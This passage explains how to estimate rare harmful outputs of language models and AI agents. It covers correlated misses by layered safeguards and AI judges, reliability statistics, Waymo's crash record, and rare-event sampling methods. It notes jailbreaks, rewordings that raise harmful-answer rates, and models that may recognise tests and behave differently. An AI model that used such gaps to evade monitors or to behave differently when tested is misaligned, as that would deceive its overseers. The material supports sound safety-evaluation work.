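For Haiku and Opus, *p* is 0.105 and *r* is about 0.43, which gives 0.011 + 0.041, or 5.2%. As safeguards improve, *p*² shrinks much faster than the other term, so correlation accounts for most of the joint failures, as the beta factor did for the reactor. If each judge missed only one case in 1,000 and the correlation stayed at 0.43, the pair would miss about 430 cases in a million, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent. Nobody has shown whether the correlation would stay that high for such rare failures.

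The same data gives a rough estimate for a whole stack. Suppose a model complies with one dangerous request in 1,000, and its input filter, output filter and judge fail together as often as Yang's three Claude judges. Multiplying the layers' individual miss rates, as if they failed independently, gives about 2 harmful replies per million dangerous requests. With the measured overlap, all three outer layers miss 26 cases in 560, which gives about 46 per million. Even this estimate assumes that the requests that get past the model's training are no harder than average for the other layers to catch. If the outer layers miss all of those requests, the rate stays at 1,000 per million.

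Real stacks may do better than Yang's judges, which all looked at the same description of the same action. An input filter reads the request and an output filter reads the reply, so the output filter may recognise a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. This is like measuring temperature in one channel and pressure in the other. But if a company builds both filters from its main model, they may still have the same gaps in knowledge.

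### Safeguards that don't rely on a model's judgement

Fixed rules worked well beside a judge because they don't depend on a model understanding anything, but they missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set of cloud computing cases they hadn't been written to cover. Yang also found no proof that the rules and judges were fully independent, and the study included no attackers who adapted to the safeguards. A new set of rules would have looked like progress to a company that tested only the rules, because it missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but it caught none of those that the panels of three judges had let through.

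Some safeguards work without having to detect danger. If an agent's bank account allows payments of at most $200 a day, a misunderstanding can't cost more than $200 a day through that account, even if another model fails to catch the mistake. An agent with permission to read a database but not to change it can't delete the records by accident. Such limits reduce the severity of a failure as well as its probability. But they also restrict useful work, and they can't stop harm that an agent does within its permissions, such as giving bad medical advice.

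Human approval adds a different kind of judgement if the reviewer examines the request. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every referral to a human counted as a success, but 9.8% if none did. A reviewer with hundreds of requests to approve may approve them without checking, and one who reads only an AI-written summary may repeat the AI's mistakes. Approval is most useful when the reviewer can see the action itself and has time to refuse it.

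Companies can also create a common cause of failure by accident. If the same AI model writes the spending cap, the permission rules and the approval screen, one misunderstanding could end up in all three, much as the same geometrical mistake appeared in programs written by different coding agents. A company can reduce that risk by having different people write and test each safeguard, and by switching off one layer at a time in a test system to see what the others catch.

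## What testing can show about rare failures

The simplest way to find out how often a program fails is to run it many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is often zero, which could mean that the program never fails or that the test was too short. Statisticians can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a count of zero.

### The rule of three

If a program has a small probability *p* of failing on each of *n* independent trials, its chance of never failing is about e^(−*np*), which is 5% when *np* = 3. A program with a failure probability of 3/*n* or more would therefore fail at least once in about 95% of such tests. If no failure occurs, testers can be 95% confident that:

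*p* < 3/*n*

The rule of three says that if a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. One failure during the test raises the 95% limit to 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. The rule also works when *n* is hours of running instead of trials.

| Limit to demonstrate | Failure-free testing needed | How long that is |
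|---|---|---|
| One in a million per query | 3 million queries | Under two minutes of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic |
| One in a billion per query | 3 billion queries | 29 hours of that traffic |
| One in 90 trillion per query | 270 trillion queries | About 300 years of that traffic |
| One in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | Over 340,000 years for one machine |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety devices, that includes the same figure of 3 billion hours.

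A model whose true failure rate is exactly at a limit of one in a million will usually fail a test that requires 3 million queries without a failure. It has a 5% chance of passing, compared with 74% for a model that fails once in 10 million queries. A developer therefore needs a model much better than the limit, or a longer test that allows a few failures.

### Two papers from 1993

In 1993 two pairs of researchers, using different kinds of statistics, each concluded that testing couldn't show that software meets failure limits as strict as aviation's.

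In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With ten copies they would wait 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because the equipment is so expensive.

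They also showed why backup programs don't avoid the problem. Suppose engineers use three separately written programs, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably not catch two failing at once. The engineers might then assume the failures were independent, and would underestimate the risk more than 300-fold.

Littlewood and Strigini took a Bayesian approach, which starts from an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the test results. An assessor who begins by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees the program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, should put the chance of another *t* failure-free hours at:

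*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. This is consistent with the rule of three, because after *t*₀ failure-free hours this assessor would be 95% sure that the failure rate was below 3/*t*₀ per hour.

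Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that few assessors know so little about a program. An assessor may know that skilled people wrote it using good methods. But when the test is short, nearly all of the final confidence comes from such prior beliefs. In one of their examples, the assessor wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, after testing it for only 1,000. The assessor must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so 1,000 hours without failure raised it by only about four percentage points.

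A company's past successes rarely justify a strong prior belief. If all *n* of the company's past projects using the same method met the limit, an assessor who started with no opinion of the method should put the next project's probability of success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%. The remaining 8% chance of missing the limit is far too high for a program that must almost never fail.

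### Why fixing bugs brings diminishing returns

Programmers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, so a program should become more reliable as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini used data from tests of a military-style command and control system to show how slowly this can happen. After each failure, they estimated the mean time to the next one.

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
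|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 71 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

This happens because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Suppose a program has three faults, which cause failures once every 10, 1,000 and 100,000 hours. Programmers will probably find the first within a day or two, but may need more than a decade of continuous running to find the third. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

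Butler and Finelli extended the same kind of curve down to the failure rate allowed in aviation. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than one in 1,000 after programmers had removed several bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for a flight computer, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

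These calculations assume that every repair works, but a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Testing can rule this out only if the repaired program runs for a long time without a failure, which brings back the original problem.

### Programs that might be perfect

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades. Many people had cited their original paper as proof that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never set such a limit and that a single limit for all systems would be absurd. How low a probability testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing they can do.

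Computers had also become much faster and cheaper, so engineers could simulate very long tests. They still could not be sure that the simulated conditions were realistic, or that the test oracle (the program or person that decides if each answer is right) could be trusted. Safety targets had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than the target for a reactor 20 years earlier.

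The review also distinguished evidence that a program is perfect from evidence that it rarely fails. Careful programming, or a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, may persuade an assessor that the program has no faults, but it doesn't show how often the program would fail if it had one.

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains how to turn confidence that a program is perfect into a limit on its probability of failure. A perfect program never fails, so the chance of failure can't exceed the chance that the program is imperfect. An assessor who is 99.9% sure that a program is perfect can put its probability of failure on demand at no more than 1 in 1,000, even if a flawed version would fail every time.

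This helps most when a simple monitor guards a complicated system. Suppose the system fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The two then fail together at most once in a million demands. Engineers can multiply these numbers because whether the monitor is perfect doesn't vary from one input to the next. They can't multiply the failure rates of two programs in this way, because the same hard inputs may cause both to fail. The assessor's doubts about the system and the monitor may still be related, for example if the same person might have misunderstood what both were supposed to do.

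A language model is a poor candidate for perfection because nobody can write a complete specification of a good answer. A short program that stops an AI agent from spending more than $200 a day is a much better candidate. Even for that program, the 99.9% would be partly a guess. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

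Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for software altogether. They describe a program whose counter overflows on the 65,536th run. After 65,535 perfect runs, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 21,845, yet the next run is certain to fail. Rushby answers this sort of objection by arguing that a fault always causes a failure in the right circumstances, but those circumstances arise with some probability.

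That answer works when the circumstances vary unpredictably from one trial to the next, but not for the counter, because each run brings the failure closer. The objection applies only weakly to a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh and picks its words partly at random. It applies more strongly to an AI agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks, since small errors could accumulate in the notes and cause a failure that no short test would reveal.

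### What changes with a language model

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their conclusion, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test over a million years of use in 16 days. The same test would take over a million years for a flight computer, which handles about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because computers that control aircraft don't receive inputs so rarely.

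Chatbots come much closer to the exception. Each user sends only a few queries a day, while a developer can run thousands of test queries at once. At a tenth of a cent per query, 3 million queries would cost $3,000 and 3 billion would cost $3 million. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost $3 billion, so developers need methods that use fewer samples for the rarest failures.

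Running many trials helps only if they resemble real use. Rushby describes a valid random test as one in which each kind of input appears exactly as often as in real operation. A developer can come close by drawing test queries at random from recent conversations, although users may behave differently next month. Suppose the test leaves out 1 in 10,000 real queries, such as all those in a particular language. The model might fail on every one of them, so even a billion successful trials couldn't show, without further assumptions, that the overall failure rate was below 1 in 10,000.

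The number of trials can also be misleading. If a developer produces 3 million queries by rewording 3,000 requests a thousand times each, the test covers only 3,000 situations. If failures depend mainly on the situation and hardly at all on the wording, the rule of three gives a limit of about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. Daniels and Tudor make a similar point about time. Running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives a million hours of testing, but it doesn't show that any copy can run for two hours. Similarly, a million five-minute tasks are weak evidence about how an AI agent will behave over a week. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

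### When the judge makes mistakes

The 3 million replies are too many for people to read, so developers often use another language model as a judge to decide which ones are failures. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and the judge is wrong about one in 1,000 harmful replies and one in 1,000 harmless ones. The test should produce about three harmful replies, and the judge will probably catch them all. But it will also flag about 3,000 harmless ones. A developer who accepted its verdicts would report a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high.

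Having people check the replies that the judge flags is better than subtracting the 3,000 expected false alarms from the total. The number of false alarms varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 55, which is far larger than the three real failures. Checking 3,000 replies at two minutes each takes 100 hours.

Missed failures are harder to correct because nobody reads the replies that the judge passes. If the judge catches a fraction *s* of harmful replies and people find no real failures among those it flags, the limit becomes:

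*p* < 3 / (*n* × *s*)

With 3 million trials, a judge that catches half the harmful replies raises the limit from one in a million to two in a million. A judge that catches only 1% raises it to 1 in 10,000. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness, because if one reply in a million is harmful, a judge that called every reply harmless would be 99.9999% accurate.

Developers can measure *s* by mixing known harmful replies into the test. If the judge catches 300 out of 300, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of replies like those. It may still miss kinds of harmful replies that nobody thought to include.

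### Every update restarts the count

A new version of a model may fail where the old one succeeded, so its trials have to start again from zero, even when the only change is a repair. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each fault fixed. Neither program has known faults at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to fail again in the next 10,000 hours. Similarly, a developer who finds three harmful replies and retrains the model to avoid them can't count the original test as a pass.

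Repeating a test of 3 million queries after each update is affordable. Starting over is a bigger problem for evidence from real use, which takes time to collect. If a company replaces its model every month and handles 2.5 billion queries a day, each version answers about 75 billion. With no failures, those answers would be enough to show a failure rate below one in 25 billion. But the company would have to learn of every failure, and a user who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with the resulting illness.

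### The record of self-driving cars

Among systems that learned much of their behaviour from data, self-driving cars have the best-documented safety record. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Some comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles, and the fleets of the time would have taken tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. GlobalSpec quotes Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

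By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
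| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of fault. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study also found a much lower rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

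The figure for serious crashes is the least certain because it rests on only three cases. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a large improvement.

The record can't yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The company doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate used in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance and a 20% chance of at most one. Even a record of no deaths would only just reach the usual standard of 95% confidence. The rate on city streets may also differ from the national one.

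With so few expected deaths, one ambiguous case can change the result. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's comparison, but if it were, this crash would count under Waymo's rules, whoever was to blame.

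Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars could prevent many deaths, provided that the simulated road users behave as real ones would.

Waymo was able to show an improvement on serious injuries partly because human drivers cause them fairly often, about once in 5 million miles. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would be much harder to demonstrate. It requires 3 billion failure-free hours, and Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 14 million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour.

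The company pools the miles driven by all versions of its software instead of restarting the count with each update. It argues that separate counts would leave too little data for each version, and it checks every new release separately before using it. Pooling is reasonable if updates rarely make the cars worse, but years of good results could hide a recent harmful change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by one of the researchers who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, describes a compromise in which safe driving adds to engineers' existing confidence and later calculations allow for changes to the car or its use. Strong claims about safety remain hard to prove even with this approach.

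Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively few miles. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the stoppage followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets had provided little evidence about how the cars would handle freeway construction zones.

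## Estimating how often a language model produces rare harmful outputs

Ordinary testing is impractical for the rarest failures because it would take trillions of samples, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate very small probabilities from thousands. Some of these methods come from statistical physics and computational chemistry, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to adapt them to language models.

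Whether a chatbot gives a harmful answer depends on two sources of randomness, which query a user sends and which answer the model samples. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering any given query harmfully, while another always gives a harmful answer to one query in a million and never to the rest. Both give one harmful answer per million queries on average. But if someone sends the same ordinary query a million times, they will probably get a harmful answer from the first model and almost certainly won't from the second.

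### Searching for the inputs that cause a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random input would make a model produce one particular token, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous output. The model always chose its most probable next token, so only the input was random. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from ARC, the research group behind the work, connects this to real harms. A developer could replace the token with a "catastrophe detector", a program that judges whether an action proposed by the model would do large-scale damage.

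Wu and Hilton used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbles of English words. To find each token's true probability, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. With that many ordinary runs, a token with a probability of 1 in a million has a 6% chance of appearing at least once.

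The more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. If a program takes six random digits and fails only on 777777, it fails once in a million draws on average. A tester can change the draw so that each digit is a 7 half the time instead of a tenth of the time, and the program then fails once in 64 draws. Each 7 is now five times too likely, so each failure should count as only (1/5)⁶, or 0.000064, of a failure. If 640 draws produce ten failures, the estimate is 10 × 0.000064 / 640, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million draws to produce as many failures.

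The general formula, for *k* samples, is:

P(failure) ≈ (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of sample *x* under the original distribution and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the altered one. The last factor, *h*(*x*), is 1 if the sample is a failure and 0 if it isn't.

With a language model, nobody knows in advance which inputs correspond to 777777. Wu and Hilton searched for them in two ways. The simpler search scores every possible input token by how strongly it pushes the model towards the target output, then samples the high-scoring tokens more often. The other search randomly changes one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score. It can find tokens that matter only in combination.

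Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require a failing input. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally on the way to its output. Wu and Hilton recorded the final activations for about 65,000 random inputs, split each input's activations into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This gave 4.3 billion synthetic sets of activations, and they calculated what fraction would produce the target token. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. A cruder version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

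The table gives the typical factor by which each method's estimates missed the true probability, calculated from the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed guess for all tokens | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the scores | 11 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, scoring tokens separately | 4 | 7 |
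| Importance sampling, changing one token at a time | 6 | 5 |

Even the best methods were typically wrong by a factor of four or five, and that was after Wu and Hilton had adjusted the raw estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

Importance sampling also fails when nobody can find a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output would take an impossible amount of computing, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. Yet the probability is easy to work out by treating the output as random, so that each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs is about equally likely. This is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation despite its poorer results. A developer could also train a model to lower such an estimate,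 making a failure rarer without having an example of it.

### Breaking a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same small models and the same range of probabilities. They found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often failed to find any input that worked and gave an estimate of zero. Their own method breaks the rare event into a chain of likelier ones:

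P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 given the previous one, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate a probability of that size. Each step brings the model closer to producing the target token, as measured by comparing that token's score with the score of the highest-scoring other token.

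The procedure starts with a large collection of activations. It discards those below the first level, records the fraction kept, and replaces the discarded ones with copies of the rest. It then changes the copies slightly at random, without letting any drop below the level, and moves on to the next level. The estimate is the product of these fractions. A weakness is that the activations come from a statistical distribution fitted to real ones, so some may not correspond to any text a person could type.

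The best method depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates. When they penalised errors in both directions about equally, their method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more, recombined activations did better than their method, because recombined activations tend to give overestimates. Wu and Hilton's main scoring rule also penalises underestimates more heavily. If *p* is the true probability and *q* the estimate, the penalty is *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

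A developer might well prefer to err on the high side, because an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model, while an overestimate could lead only to some unnecessary testing. But an overestimate works as a safety margin only if its size is predictable, and recombined activations overestimated most for the rarest tokens. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) makes a similar point about another forecasting method. It argues that an overestimate whose size depends on the model is not a reliable margin, and that a developer can instead add a margin to an accurate forecast.

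The rarest tokens are the hardest to use for comparing methods. A one-in-a-billion token turned up only about four times in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate treated as its true probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

In normal use, a query that produced a refusal in testing might produce something harmful the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with an elicitation probability, the chance that a given query, sampled once, makes a model show a specified behaviour. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

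1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of the risk of rare harmful outputs often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to elicit them, and a small test will probably miss those queries. Anthropic's research summary, *Forecasting rare behaviors*, gives the example of a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safety training) that might fail in thousands of tests but work after a million attempts in real use.

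Jones and colleagues estimate the highest elicitation probabilities by extrapolation. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity:

score that one query in *n* exceeds = *A* + *B* × ln *n*

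They fit *A* and *B* to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of *n*. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent in the top elicitation probability by the same proportion. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third each time, such as from 6 to 4.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
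|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^(−1.19), or about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

To test this, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models they tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024. For most of the experiments, the "behaviour" was a single fixed sentence containing harmful information, because they could calculate its probability directly, without sampling answers.

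The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That share was 86% for misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000. As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The baseline underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

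On average, the straight-line forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 and the log-normal ones by a factor of about 250. If 72% of the straight-line forecasts were wrong by less than a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000, on average, to bring the overall average to 50.

A fixed sentence is also a narrow definition of harm, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those containing a telltale keyword. The typical error was only a factor of 1.5, but 500 answers per query can reveal only fairly high elicitation probabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about very low ones.

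### When the highest scores don't follow the line

The straight-line forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures in use. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a style of writing that reliably defeats the model's safety training. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of containing one, while 90,000 queries in real use will contain about nine. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores will not reveal that such queries exist.

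Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply to each message would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 messages to forecast the worst of 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the second group was only eight times as large.

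These results don't contradict the 34% that Jones and colleagues found. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if the line is straight, the forecast tends to be slightly too high, because the usual way of plotting the points makes the highest test scores look a little less rare than they are on average. Jones and colleagues wrote their queries with one language model and a fixed set of instructions, which probably made them more uniform than messages from real users. A developer should therefore check the forecast on real traffic before using it.

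Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that the forecast is more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of training queries into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat messages, a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model cut it by a factor of about three.

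Training a model against a risk score can make the score less meaningful. The password score depended only on the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, while the untrained model leaked the password in 388.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

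Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss if it takes only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks. First they collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next token. Then they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request.

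| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, so false alarms could have inflated these figures. The result for Olmo suggests the effect was limited. Even if all of Olmo's apparently harmful answers were false alarms, the judge's error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. At that rate, false alarms would account for about 18% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B, far below the 74% that Angell and colleagues found. This assumes the judge makes such mistakes equally often with every model.

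Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered, less safe version of the model and corrected for the change with the formula that Wu and Hilton used. Here, *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the same answer under the original and altered models.

For example, suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those harmful answers. Out of 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 500 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. Together they count as 0.1 harmful answers per 1,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is 1 in 10,000. A thousand answers from the original model would have only about a 10% chance of including a harmful one.

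In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for milder failures, such as inventing facts or telling users what they want to hear. The method also produced much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, but ordinary sampling could not confirm these because it stopped at 10,000 answers per request.

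### When the altered model fails in a different way

Importance sampling can produce a badly wrong estimate if the altered model rarely gives the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even when the altered model gives many harmful answers.

Suppose the original model gives harmful information as a list once in a million times and as a story once in 10,000 times. The altered model gives the list half the time, but the story only once in 100,000 times. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered model will contain about 500 lists and, 99% of the time, no stories. The estimate is then one in a million, about 100 times too low. In the remaining 1% of cases, a story appears and counts as ten harmful answers, so the estimate is about 1 in 100,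 which is about 100 times too high. The method is right on average, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate that is far too low.

A developer can also blend a less safe version with the original. As the original model's share of the blend rises, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers tends to fall roughly linearly, so the developer can measure the rate in blends where harmful answers are common and extend the line to the original model. With a small model, Qwen 3 4B, this took up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. That saving applies to the limited task of distinguishing requests that the model never complied with in 100,000 tries from those it complied with at least once. A blend could also miss the stories in the example above, because adding more of the altered model would make only lists more common.

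*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sampling only from the original model. Like Parulekar and Liu's method, it copies the most promising cases, but the cases are unfinished answers instead of invented activations. The program writes many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group them, using the model's activations and later the judge's scores. It then gives each group an equal number of continuations.

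For instance, if 2 of 100 unfinished answers look risky, the program continues a total of 50 copies of those two and cuts the other 98 down to 50. The 50 risky copies still represent only 2% of the total, so each counts as 0.04%. If five of them are harmful and none of the other answers are, the estimate is 0.2%. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

For three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates were off by 14 to 26%, compared with 31 to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method with the same number of samples. These harmful answers weren't especially rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 4%. For a rarer event, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000 in a tiny story-writing model, the best version of the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

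Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when a company changes its definition of harmful. In another experiment, they widened the definition and made new estimates with each method from the samples it had already drawn. The methods that rely on an altered distribution gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on answers that met the old definition. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' method were within about 2%.

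### The effect of rewording

Angell and colleagues also measured how much the risk depends on a request's exact wording. They had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each. The new versions kept the meaning and added no jailbreaks, much like different people's phrasings of the same request. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

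For one request, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, and a 19% chance with the riskiest of 25 alternative wordings. If users chose among the 26 wordings at random, at least 0.7% of their requests would get a harmful answer, nearly 8,000 times the rate for the original wording. A developer who can sample 10,000 answers to a request may therefore learn more from 100 answers to each of 100 wordings than from 10,000 answers to one.

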